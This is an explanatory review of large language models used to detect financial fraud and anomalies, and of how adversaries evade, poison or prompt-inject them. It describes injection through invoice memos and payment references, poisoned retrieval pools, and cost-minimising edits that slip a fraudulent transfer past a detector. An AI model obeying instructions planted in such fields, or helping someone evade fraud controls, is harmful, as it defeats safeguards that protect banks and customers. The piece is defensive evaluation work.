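# Language models as anomaly detectors in finance, and how to keep them robust to manipulated inputs

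## Financial anomaly detection and the ways to deceive it

Financial anomaly detection is the search for payments, accounting records and company reports that depart from what is normal for their setting. Banks use it to stop card fraud and look for money laundering. Auditors use it to decide which ledger entries to examine more closely, and researchers use it to study misreporting by companies. For a long time, detection relied on fixed rules and statistical models. In the last few years, researchers have added large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, partly because so much financial data includes text.

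The people under scrutiny often supply that data. Customers type payment references, bookkeepers write memos, and companies draft their own annual reports. Some of them will adjust what they supply until it passes. An *adversary* here is a person or firm that deliberately changes data so that the detector errs in their favour. The *detector* is the whole system that scores a record and uses the score to decide whether to flag or pass it.

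### Anomaly and fraud

A bank receives a card payment as a short row of fields giving the amount, merchant, time, country and whether the card was physically present. A transfer adds a payee and often a line of free text. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu et al., 2025) describes the journal entry, the basic record of bookkeeping, as a debit and a credit across one or more accounts, with a date, a user, tax rates, amounts and a written description. An account network represents accounts as points and payments as lines between them. Each payment in a laundering scheme may look ordinary, and only the pattern is odd, as when forty small accounts pay into one that empties within the hour. Company filings mix tables of figures with many pages of management's prose.

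In all of these, an anomaly may or may not be fraud. A retired teacher who buys a car has made an anomalous payment but done nothing wrong. For ledgers, *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017) distinguishes "global" anomalies, where a single value is rare, from "local" ones, where each value is common but the combination is rare. Auditors and forensic accountants tend to associate global anomalies with error. Local anomalies are much harder to find, because perpetrators imitate regular activity. The follow-up paper, *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space* (2019), gives an unusual pairing of two ordinary ledger accounts as an example of a local anomaly.

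Fraud can also look normal. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which uses data reported by the industry, attributes 71% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, by number, to manipulation of the payer. In these cases the real customer is deceived into sending the money. Fraudulent transfers don't stand out by size either. They averaged €2,155, against €5,370 for transfers in general, though large corporate payments raise the second figure. A system that is excellent at detecting unusual transactions could miss much of this fraud, so anyone evaluating a detector needs to check whether its test labels mark fraud or only unusual transactions.

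### Scores, thresholds and rare events

Most detectors give each record a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more legitimate customers, so the right setting depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its detector flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. This gives 800 true positives (TP, frauds flagged), 200 false negatives (FN, frauds passed), 9,990 false positives (FP, honest payments flagged) and 989,010 true negatives (TN, honest payments passed). The usual performance measures all come from these four counts.

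| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of frauds caught | 80% |
| False-positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of honest payments flagged | 1% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are fraud | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all payments | 98.98% |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.14 |
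| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP×TN − FP×FN) ÷ √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.24 |

More than nine in ten of the 10,790 alerts flag honest payments. This isn't a fault in the detector: honest payments so outnumber fraudulent ones that 1% of them is more than 80% of the frauds. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the bank would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.08%. Accuracy is close to useless here, since a detector that passed every payment would score 99.9% and catch no fraud. F1 ignores true negatives, so the many honest payments that are easy to classify cannot inflate it. MCC uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a detector whose flags are unrelated to fraud.

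The hypothetical fraud rate of one in a thousand is higher than the actual rates for card payments and credit transfers. The EBA and ECB counted about 17.06 million fraudulent card payments among 111.05 billion in 2024, or 0.015%, and the share for credit transfers was 0.002%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to about 1.2% for card payments and below 0.2% for credit transfers.

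Another common measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare fraud is, which makes it useful for comparing two rankings but misleading as a forecast of workload. A curve that runs in straight lines through the invented bank's one operating point has an AUC of about 0.90, even though most of the detector's alerts are wrong.

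*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, notes that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both false positives and false negatives at once. It adds that trying to meet these demands together leaves models open to attack.

### What a language model adds

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. It can then summarise, classify or answer questions about new text. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Nie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes zero-shot use, where the model performs a task without specific training for it, from fine-tuning, where developers train the model further on examples of the task. With either approach, there are several ways to obtain a suspicion score from the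 model.

Financial institutions want language models as anomaly detectors partly because traditional models work mainly on structured fields and can extract little from a memo that reads "as discussed, usual arrangement". Confirmed cases of fraud are scarce, and a language model needs fewer of them because it already has general knowledge. It can also explain why it flagged something. An auditor can then challenge that explanation, though it may not be the real reason.

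The study by Kadir and colleagues shows why language models are attractive as anomaly detectors. Auditors usually screen ledgers with journal entry tests, which are fixed rules for suspicious patterns. On a simulated ledger of 5,000 entry groups, 50 of them anomalous, the rules caught all 50 anomalies but raised 942 false alarms. Mistral-8B, a small, openly available language model given a written prompt and no retraining, caught 48 and raised 12 false alarms. The published precision figures, 0.53 for the rules and 0.90 for Mistral-8B, are averages over the anomalous and normal classes, so they overstate precision on anomalies, especially for the rules. For anomalies alone, the counts give a precision of about 5% for the rules and 80% for Mistral-8B.

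That large gain does not extend to language models in general. On the same ledger, GPT-5-mini raised 466 false alarms and the larger Mistral Small 22B raised 711. Isolation Forest, an older statistical method for finding outliers, caught all 50 anomalies with 169 false alarms. The anomaly labels also came from a simulator, which made one entry group in a hundred anomalous. If Mistral-8B kept the same error rates on a ledger where one group in a thousand was anomalous, its precision would drop from 80% to about 28%.

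It is hard to tell from published work how much of this carries over to daily operation. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, coded 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found that most place the language model in a selective or supporting role around an existing system. None of the 18 cleanly reports the time per decision, the dollar cost per decision, or calibration, meaning whether records with a score of 0.8 turn out to be fraud about 80% of the time. That literature barely covers card scoring inside banks, perhaps partly because publishing details would help fraudsters. Some banks may well have better unpublished figures.

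### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

Research on attacks against machine learning predates language models. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Biggio and colleagues with a formal framework that separates attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training. In finance, neither kind requires breaking into a computer. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversaries there often work through legitimate channels, by shaping inputs the system already expects from them.

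*Evasion* means changing a record so that a trained detector passes it, without changing the detector itself. For example, if an office's expense checker flags taxi receipts from after midnight, an employee who got home at 00:10 might write 23:55 on the claim.

*Poisoning* means corrupting the past cases, labels or updates from which the detector learns. Suppose the same office retrains its checker every quarter on claims that a manager has marked as fine or not fine, and the manager marks every late taxi as fine, even those that were plainly trips to a party. After a few quarters, the checker treats everyone's late taxis as ordinary. Extrapolating from an experiment on synthetic data, Zeng and colleagues warn that small amounts of poisoning over many rounds of retraining could shift the thresholds of credit and fraud models while headline accuracy appears stable.

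*Prompt injection* is text inside the data that a model treats as an instruction, so it works only on models that follow written instructions. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes the direct form, where the attacker writes the prompt, from the indirect form, where the instruction sits in outside material that the system fetches, such as a web page. Financial screening mostly faces the indirect form, because suppliers do not prompt the customer's audit software themselves but do write the memo lines that end up in its prompt. As a harmless example, the memo on a café invoice might list twelve coffees and then ask any automated reader to finish its answer with the word "biscuit". If "biscuit" appears in the audit note, the model has treated the memo as an instruction. A formula that uses only amounts and dates is not vulnerable to this attack. Kadir and colleagues list injection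 through free-text fields among the risks of their own method.

The categories overlap a little. A memo whose wording leads the model to pass a false invoice has the effect of evasion, but this attack has a separate name because its mechanism and remedies differ.

### Deliberate manipulation and random noise

Financial data often contains accidental errors. Clerks mistype amounts, clocks drift, and one system drops a country code that another requires. Engineers can test how a detector handles such errors by adding random ones to good records and checking that its results stay about the same. The test is useful, but it is weak evidence of robustness to adversaries, because they search for inputs the detector gets wrong instead of making random changes.

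A detector can be 99% reliable on average for a false invoice and still fail completely in the worst case. If a fraudster could plausibly word and date the invoice in 1,000 ways and the detector flags 990 of them, a version picked at random gets caught 99% of the time. A fraudster who can keep submitting versions needs to find only one of the remaining ten. Random guessing has about a 63% chance of success within 100 independent tries, provided nobody closes the account after the first few alerts, and any hint about which versions came closer shortens the search.

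The same distinction applies to a whole detector. Let f(x) be 1 when the detector flags record x and 0 when it passes it. Let E(x) be the set containing x and every altered version of it that the adversary could submit within the limits of cost, law, accounting rules and data format. Recall is the average of f(x) over all frauds. *Robust recall* is the average, over the same frauds, of the minimum of f over E(x), so a fraud counts as caught only if the detector flags every version in E(x).

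Suppose that 500 of the 800 frauds the detector catches at the invented bank have at least one disguise that would get past it. Robust recall is then 30%, compared with ordinary recall of 80%. If adversaries find all those disguises, accuracy falls only from 98.98% to 98.93%, so a manager who tracked accuracy alone would not notice the missed frauds.

How hard real adversaries search is partly an empirical question. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacker in the research literature as typically solving an optimisation problem to find a small change that flips the decision. Recent methods that use only the model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Much of that work concerns images, which give an attacker more freedom than a payment record because the attacker can slightly change any pixel.

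Payment statistics show fraudsters adapting in cruder ways. EBA (2025) reports that new types of fraud often target payments exempt from strong customer authentication, the two-factor identity check that EU law requires, or trick legitimate users into authenticating a fraudulent payment. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the check. Other differences between countries could explain some of that gap, but random error would not be expected to concentrate where controls are weakest.

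Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, investigators identified 100 that someone had altered to fool it. The alterations were simple, such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. The sample included only pages marked as uncertain, so it gives no count of the altered pages that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate.

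## Getting an anomaly score from a language model

How a detector turns a record into a score determines which alterations help an adversary. Because language models work on text, most designs begin with *serialization*, which means writing out a table row, such as a payment's fields, or an account network as text. The designs differ considerably after that step, and so do the fields an outsider can use to influence the score.

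### Embeddings with a separate classifier

In the most limited use of a language model, the model only computes embeddings, and another program uses them to decide which records are anomalous. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a piece of text, and similar texts get similar lists. Bakumenko, Plant and colleagues (2024) applied embeddings to journal entries from the ledgers of several anonymous companies in *Advancing Anomaly Detection*.

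One journal entry may have two lines and another four, but an ordinary classifier needs the same columns for every entry. The usual solution is to create a column for each possible account in each possible position. For the ledgers that Bakumenko and colleagues studied, that took more than 2,300 columns, nearly all of them zero in any one entry. They instead wrote each entry as a single line of text, listing the source system, account code and debit or credit sign for every item. A sentence model split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computed a vector for each token based on the tokens around it, and averaged the vectors. Every entry, whatever its length, became 384 or 768 numbers, depending on the model. They tried three small public models (all-mpnet-base-v2, all-distilroberta-v1 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2) with five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks.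 The classifier, trained on labelled entries, produces the anomaly score.

Account codes are arbitrary, so the sentence model adds no accounting knowledge to this task. Any benefit probably comes from compression. Bakumenko and colleagues report that their models beat the earlier encoding, in some settings by a large margin, but the test was small. The data had 32,100 ledger lines and 148 anomalies, which auditors constructed to resemble common errors. A fifth of those anomalies is about 30, so catching one more or one fewer changes recall by over three percentage points. Their main measure is the average of recall and the share of normal entries passed, and it does not include precision. The hypothetical bank would score 89.5% on it, even though more than nine-tenths of its alerts were false.

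A supplier has almost no way to influence this detector, because it doesn't use amounts or descriptions. An insider who posts entries has more influence, because they choose the accounts and can download the same sentence models to see which entries the models place close together.

### The probability of the whole record

A model that predicts the next word assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Tsai, Teng and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to detect anomalies in *AnoLLM*. They fine-tuned a small model on only normal rows of data, then scored each new row by how improbable it was under that model.

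Take an invented transfer of €4,800, sent at 2 a.m. to a new payee in Portugal with the reference "roof repair". The serialization template is simply "column name is value". Words and categories go in unchanged, and a missing value becomes "Unknown". For a number, the method subtracts the column's average, divides by its standard deviation and rounds to one decimal place. If the bank's transfers average €300 with a standard deviation of €900, the amount becomes 5.0. If the average hour is 14 with a standard deviation of 4, then 2 a.m. becomes −3.0. The whole row reads:

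> amount is 5.0, hour is -3.0, payee country is Portugal, new payee is yes, reference is roof repair

As a side effect, rounding gives every amount from €4,755 to just under €4,845 the same text. On 30 mostly numerical datasets, few of them financial, this rescaling raised the method's average AUC from 0.800 with raw numbers to 0.884.

The model reads the columns in random order, a new one at each training step, because a table has no natural first column. For a row x without free text, the score is

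score(x) = −(1/r) × Σⱼ Σₖ log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

where j runs over r different column orders and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the row written in order j. In principle the order shouldn't matter, since multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the same total whichever column comes first. Real models fall short of this, which is a weakness in itself, so Tsai and colleagues average over 21 orders. That means 21 runs of the model for every record.

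Free text needs a correction. A long payment reference has more tokens than a short one and would score higher whatever its content, so for text columns the method divides by the number of tokens. It also leaves the column names out of the sum. With invented probabilities for one column order, the transfer works out like this:

| Field | Probability, given the fields before it | Contribution (negative natural logarithm) |
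|---|---|---|
| amount is 5.0 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| hour is -3.0 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| payee country is Portugal | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| new payee is yes | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| reference is roof repair | 0.02 and 0.30 for the two words | (3.9 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 2.6 |
| Total | | 18.7 |

An ordinary lunchtime payment might have a total score of 5. The bank sets a threshold between the scores of ordinary and unusual payments, and can adjust it by any amount, however small, because the score is continuous.

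Tsai and colleagues tested SmolLM models with 135 million and 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Across six datasets of mixed types, their average AUCs were 0.803 and 0.810, against 0.746 for the best of twelve older methods. A version with 1.7 billion parameters did no better on average. But only two of the six datasets concern financial fraud, and the method shows no clear advantage on either. On e-commerce fraud, both smaller models reached an AUC of 1, but so did seven of the older methods, including k-nearest neighbours, which measures the distance to the closest known rows. On vehicle insurance fraud, they scored 0.569 and 0.555, little better than chance. The overall lead came mainly from datasets of fake job adverts and newsgroup posts, which contain prose. Neither financial dataset has a free-text column, so these results don't show whether reading payment references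 would help.

*f-Divergence Self-Play for Tabular Anomaly Detection via Large Language Models* (Vuong, Van and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier insurance result. The same fine-tuned model first generates imitation rows. Further training raises the probability of real normal rows relative to the imitations, and the cycle repeats. AUC on vehicle insurance rose to 0.638 and 0.642 for the two smaller models and to 0.590 for the largest. This is a worthwhile gain on a hard dataset, though F1 stayed at about 0.2.

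Both teams trained on rows they knew were normal. Banks rarely have such data, because their unflagged payments include frauds that nobody noticed.

Every field in the row contributes to the score, so a customer who chooses the amount, the hour, the payee and the wording of the reference can influence almost all of it. The customer's past payments may also be in the training data. Prompt injection is a much smaller risk, because the model here only computes probabilities. An instruction in a payment reference would probably raise the score, since such text is rare.

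### Prompting with retrieved cases

A simpler approach is to describe the records to a chatbot-style model and ask which look wrong. *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs* (2024) reported that language models could find outliers in a batch of rows without extra training. Tsai and colleagues point out that this method examines one column at a time and does worse than ECOD, a plain statistical method with the same limitation.

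Language models fail almost completely at detecting fraud when asked directly about a record. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, tested six open models this way and got F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.14. To address this, their method, FinFRE-RAG, adds *in-context examples* to the prompt, which are labelled past cases that guide the model without retraining it.

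Before the system processes the €4,800 transfer, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) learns from labelled past payments which fields best separate fraudulent payments from honest ones, and the system keeps the top ten. The system handles only numbers and categories, so it would drop the "roof repair" reference and keep the transfer's other four fields.

The system then searches the whole labelled history for payments similar to the transfer. It first keeps only those that match on the most important category, for example payments to new payees. It then adds the next condition, a payee in Portugal. If a condition would leave no payments, the system returns to the previous set. From the remaining payments, it picks the 20 whose standardised numerical values have the highest cosine similarity to the transfer's.

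Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. The transfer, a €4,800 payment in the middle of the night, has the numbers (5.0, −3.0). A €750 payment at 12:48 p.m. has the numbers (0.5, −0.3), which point in the same direction, so the system would treat the two payments as a perfect match. Such coincidences become rarer with more numerical fields, but the cases included in the prompt may still not be ones that a fraud analyst would call similar. Tan and colleagues list other distance measures as a possible improvement.

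The system then writes each of the 20 retrieved payments as a sentence followed by "It is a fraud." or "It is not a fraud.", and adds the new transfer in the same form without a label. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a score from 1 to 5 and a brief explanation. The detector flags the transfer as fraud if the score is 4 or 5. If 14 of the 20 retrieved payments were frauds, the model would probably answer 4 or 5.

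Tan and colleagues tested this on four public datasets. CCF contains real European card payments from 2013, with most fields scrambled for confidentiality. IEEE-CIS contains real transactions with hundreds of fields. CCFRAUD and PAYSIM are simulated. They drew 8,000 test cases from each dataset at its original fraud rate, kept 2,000 for tuning and used the rest as the retrieval pool. The comparison models included XGBoost, which builds decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and TabM, a recent neural network for tables. They trained both on the labelled pool, using all the fields. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs.

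| Dataset (fraud rate) | Qwen3-14B alone | Qwen3-14B with retrieved cases | Gemma 3-12B with retrieved cases | XGBoost | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF (0.17%) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CCFRAUD (5.98%) | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| IEEE-CIS (3.50%) | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| PAYSIM (0.13%) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Retrieval helps the language models a lot, but TabM still beats all of them on every dataset. Gemma 3-12B does overtake XGBoost on both simulated datasets.

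IEEE-CIS deserves the most weight because it has real payments, many fields and about 280 frauds in the test set. The precision and recall figures imply that Qwen3-14B with retrieved cases catches about 176 of these frauds and raises about 113 false alarms, while TabM catches about 213 and raises about 29 false alarms. The best language model on this dataset, GPT-OSS-120B, reaches an F1 of 0.66.

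CCF and PAYSIM are much weaker evidence. At its fraud rate, CCF's 8,000 cases contain about 14 frauds, and the PAYSIM test had 13. Tan and colleagues also warn that some of PAYSIM's balance columns reveal which transactions are fraudulent. With retrieved cases, all six models had the same recall on PAYSIM, 85%, because they followed the cases they were shown. For 11 of the 13 frauds, every retrieved case was a fraud, and for the other two, none was.

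Tan and colleagues report that Gemma 3 in particular relies on the share of frauds among the retrieved cases. A ten-line program could calculate that share, but the published comparison does not include such a baseline. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model and how much from the search.

As an alternative to retrieval, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on labelled payments. Two did better than with retrieval on the simulated CCFRAUD data, but all three did worse on IEEE-CIS, mostly because they missed more fraud.

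The tests covered Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, all open models from 2025 that a bank can run on its own machines. Frontier models from late 2026 may well do better on the same tables. Size alone predicts performance poorly, since Qwen3-Next-80B did no better than Qwen3-14B on any of the four datasets when both were given retrieved cases.

A score from 1 to 5 allows only four useful thresholds, which makes it hard to reach the false-positive rate of around 0.1% or less that acceptable precision requires. The answer format also affects accuracy. Asking for a plain yes or no instead raised Qwen3-14B's F1 on CCF from 0.31 to 0.49 but cut Gemma 3-12B's from 0.79 to 0.26. With retrieved cases, Qwen3-14B took about 10.6 seconds per IEEE-CIS payment and Gemma 3-12B about 1.4, excluding retrieval time. That may suit an overnight review, but it is too slow for a customer waiting at a till.

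Outsiders can influence this design through the selected fields of their own payment and through the case pool, which holds their earlier payments with labels that may be wrong or corrupted. Any free-text field can also carry a prompt injection. The IEEE-CIS prompt includes the purchaser's email domain, which the purchaser supplies. A bank that added payment references would give attackers much more room to insert instructions. Tan and colleagues advise testing for both prompt injection and poisoned retrieval.

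### Account networks and investigating agents

A detector has to read linked payments together to spot money laundering. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) starts from one transfer, collects the accounts and payments within a few steps of it, and converts them to text. The text lists each account and bank, then each payment as a relation between two accounts, with its amount, currency, method and time. The prompt also includes eight worked examples of laundering patterns, such as one account paying many others, and four harmless examples. GPT-4o then classifies the activity as suspicious or not and names the pattern.

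The test used 2,000 simulated cases, half of them laundering. GPT-4o reached 62.7% precision, 67.7% recall and an F1 of 65.1%, slightly below the 66.7% F1 that a program would get by flagging every case. Its accuracy was 63.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These figures imply that it flagged about 40% of the innocent transfers. If one transfer in a thousand were laundering, fewer than one alert in 500 would be correct. Pirmorad presents the work as exploratory and suggests that a cheaper model should screen first and pass only borderline cases to the language model. The study doesn't compare GPT-4o with a conventional graph or table model, so it cannot show whether that second step would be worth the expense.

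A launderer can shape much of the text that the model reads by choosing how many accounts to use, how to split the money and when to move it. Other people can also add to the text, because a payment from any stranger becomes part of the account's neighbourhood.

An agent is a language model that calls tools repeatedly and uses each result to choose its next step, so nobody has to fix the neighbourhood in advance. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 24 real cryptocurrency cases, mostly thefts, with 5.05 million transfer records from the Ethereum blockchain. The agent receives a few known transfers, looks up accounts and transactions, and submits a list of the transfers it classifies as part of the case. The list does not include graded scores. The task also differs from screening, because the agent is told at the start that a crime has occurred and where the trail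 begins.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, averaged 80.8% precision and 59.7% recall over the 24 cases, with one run per case. That is impressive for a task investigators still do largely by hand. But in the three largest cases, Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit, recall was below 2%, although precision stayed above 85%. On Upbit, the agent submitted 1,800 transfers, while earlier researchers had labelled 431,719 in that case as laundering. It stopped after 34 of its 50 permitted rounds, having retrieved less than 1% of the labelled transfers.

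An agent can retrieve relevant evidence and still fail to report it. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent retrieved all 189 laundering transfers but submitted six transfers, only one of them correct. Some omissions are defensible, since nearly all the transfers omitted in the Lendf.Me case had a value of zero. On the Bybit case, Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra alongside three GPT-5.6 models. All four were precise, but none retrieved more than about 2% of the relevant transfers. GPT-6 Astra's final list included 52% of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, while the other models' lists included less than 5% of theirs. GPT-6 Astra also used the most tokens, averaging 4.9 million per run on this case. The gap between the models was much narrower on three small cases.

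The thief creates much of the data that such an agent reads. If the thief spreads a theft over hundreds of thousands of transfers, the agent leaves most of them unexamined, even if none is disguised. Strangers can also add irrelevant transfers to an account under investigation, because anyone can send tokens to an Ethereum address.

### Company filings

Annual reports are mostly prose, so language models should do well on them. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 84 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action against over their accounts. It evaluates GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek-V4 models and four Qwen models on three tasks. The results look contradictory because each task gives the model different information.

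In the first task, a model reads management's explanation of a change in profit, along with the original and corrected figures, and judges whether the explanation is right. Five of the eight models were correct on all 34 items and the other three on 97%. But every explanation in the set was misleading, so a program that always answered "misleading" would score 100% too. The task also relies on the corrected figures, which exist only after someone has uncovered the misstatement.

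The second task comes closest to screening. The model is given a passage from the original filing and must judge whether it is misleading. GPT-5.5 identified 4.1% of the 294 passages as misleading. The best result was 24.5%, from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that reasons before answering. All the passages were misleading here too, so the test can't measure false alarms, and the Qwen model may simply be more likely to label any passage misleading. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement, because many of these passages mislead by what they omit. A sentence crediting strong customer demand reads the same whether or not the sales were real. The people who labelled the passages had the enforcement record, which the models were not given.

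In the third task, the model reads a description of the misconduct and assigns it to one of five types, such as recording revenue too early. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 52.2%, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common type. This could help sort known cases, but it doesn't detect misconduct, because the description comes from the investigation.

The second task suggests that a detector needs more than an isolated passage. It probably also needs the cash flow figures, earlier filings and information about peer companies, though Liu and colleagues did not test that combination. Management controls nearly all the input to a filing-based detector. Executives write the narrative, make the accounting estimates behind many of the figures, and have weeks to revise the wording before anyone outside the company sees it.

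### Code that strengthens an ordinary detector

The last design gives the language model no financial records and leaves the scoring to a conventional detector. In *LLM as an Algorithmist*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) give the model a description of the detector and ask it to write a program that creates anomalies the detector is likely to miss. Engineers run the program on their own data, add its output to the training set, labelled as anomalies, and train the detector to separate these from normal records.

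Isolation Forest, for example, cuts the data at random values, one column at a time, and treats a record as anomalous if a few cuts separate it from the rest. It would quickly separate the €4,800 transfer at 2 a.m., but not an anomaly surrounded by normal payments. The program therefore creates anomalies by taking the normal records with the highest anomaly scores and changing them in ways that keep them hard to separate. The same program works for any dataset used with that detector. Ye and colleagues report consistent gains for several detectors across 36 benchmark datasets. The method assumes that the invented anomalies resemble what a real offender would do. If they look more like unusual but honest customers, training on them could cause false alarms.

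This arrangement loses the main advantage of a language model, because it cannot read a memo or explain an alert. However, customers and suppliers cannot send text to the model, so they cannot inject prompts through a record. They can still alter the fields that the conventional detector uses and the past records on which engineers run the program. The program also needs protection, because it shows which anomalies the original detector tends to miss.

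## Defining what an adversary can change and learn

Robust recall depends on E(x), the set of altered records an adversary could submit, so testers must define that set before they can measure robust recall. They do this with a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. They should write it before running any tests, because choosing the limits afterwards would let them make almost any detector look strong or weak.

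Suppose the €4,800 transfer to Portugal from the earlier example is fraudulent. A thief has stolen a customer's online banking login and is sending the money to an account the thief controls. The bank's detector works like FinFRE-RAG, except that its prompt also includes the payment reference. The bank holds any payment that scores 4 or 5.

### Who controls each field

| Field | Value | Source | What the thief can do |
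|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €4,800 | Payer | Choose any positive amount up to the balance |
| Time | 2 a.m. | Payer | Choose any time before the customer notices |
| Payee account and country | Portugal | Payer | Choose among the accounts they control |
| Reference | "roof repair" | Payer | Write anything that fits |
| Location of the connection | Customer's home city | Payer's device | Disguise it cheaply |
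| New payee | Yes | Bank's history | Change it only by paying that account earlier |
| Transfers in the past 24 hours | 1, totalling €4,800 | Bank's history | Move it by sending more, less or later |
| Amount ÷ customer's usual transfer | 16 | Bank's history | Move it through the amount |
| Payee's name matches the account | Yes | Payee's bank | Nothing, short of finding another account |
| Last change of SIM card | Three years ago | Phone company | Nothing |

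The sorting depends on the type of fraud. If a fraudster persuades the real customer to make the transfer, as in most fraudulent credit transfers in the EBA and ECB figures, the location is genuine and the fraudster doesn't need to disguise it.

Customers can indirectly change the fields that a bank computes from history, even though they don't enter those fields themselves. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, give an example from card payments. Spending on a card totals 1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of 100. If a fraudster cuts that payment to 50, the hourly total falls to 1,150.

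Making one computed field look less suspicious often makes another look more so. Splitting the €4,800 into two equal transfers halves the amount of each, but it raises the count to two and leaves the day's total unchanged. Delaying the second transfer by a day lowers the daily total but not the weekly one. The thief also loses time, and the extra transfer gives the detector and the customer another chance to spot the theft.

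These links make many combinations of values impossible. For example, if a record shows only one transfer today, for €2,400, the daily total can't be €4,800. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard attack algorithms edit the computed fields directly and may return a combination that no real payment could produce. A realistic test edits the raw payment and then recomputes every field that depends on it.

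### The least costly edit

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the natural limit on an adversary is cost. Let V(x) be the set of valid records that the adversary could produce from x, and let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning x into x′. With f as defined earlier, the adversary's problem is to find the cheapest valid record that the detector passes:

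minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in V(x), subject to f(x′) = 0.

The solution gives each fraud a price, which is the cost of the cheapest change that gets it past the detector. A fraud that passes unaltered has a price of zero. If the adversary will spend at most B, then E(x) contains the records in V(x) that cost no more than B, and robust recall is the share of frauds with a price above B.

Suppose two edits would get the €4,800 transfer past the detector. The thief could cut the amount to €1,900 and lose €2,900. Or the thief could send the full amount at noon to a domestic account. Renting the account costs €700, and the greater risk that the customer is awake and sees the transfer adds an expected loss of perhaps €100. The second edit is cheaper, at €800, and leaves a profit of €4,000. A thief who only wanted money would have no reason to disguise the transfer if the cheapest way cost more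 than €4,800, so the bank can remove the incentive without making evasion impossible.

Kireev and colleagues build this into a second version of the problem, in which the adversary accepts any edit that leaves a profit of at least τ. The adversary can therefore spend up to g − τ on disguising a fraud worth g, so larger frauds justify more expensive edits. In their tests on the IEEE-CIS payment data, the adversary could change only the card type, email domain and device type. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125 across three tabular models, none of which was a language model.

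The dollar costs in that experiment were estimates, and a bank would have to estimate them too. Kireev and colleagues note that the defender needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs. If the bank guesses too low, the detector will look worse than it is, but if it guesses too high, the evaluation will miss attacks that real fraudsters can afford.

### Why a fixed distance fits finance poorly

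Much of the research on adversarial examples uses a simpler limit, which comes from work on images. Every standardised feature may move by at most a small number ε:

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j.

At the example bank, the standard deviation is €900 for amounts and four hours for times. With ε = 0.1, the thief may change the amount by up to €90 and the time by up to 24 minutes, but a real thief doesn't have to respect either limit. The same rule also allows "new payee" to change from 1 to 0.9, a value no real payment can have.

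For images, the bound on an adversary's changes is meant to keep them too small for a person to see. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) applies the same aim to fraud, on the grounds that human operators inspect risky transactions. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) reply in *FRAUD-RLA* that investigators see only the few payments the system has already flagged, so a fraudster who evades the automatic check doesn't need to fool a person. This argument seems right for card payments but is less convincing for ledgers, where an auditor may also sample entries that no detector flagged.

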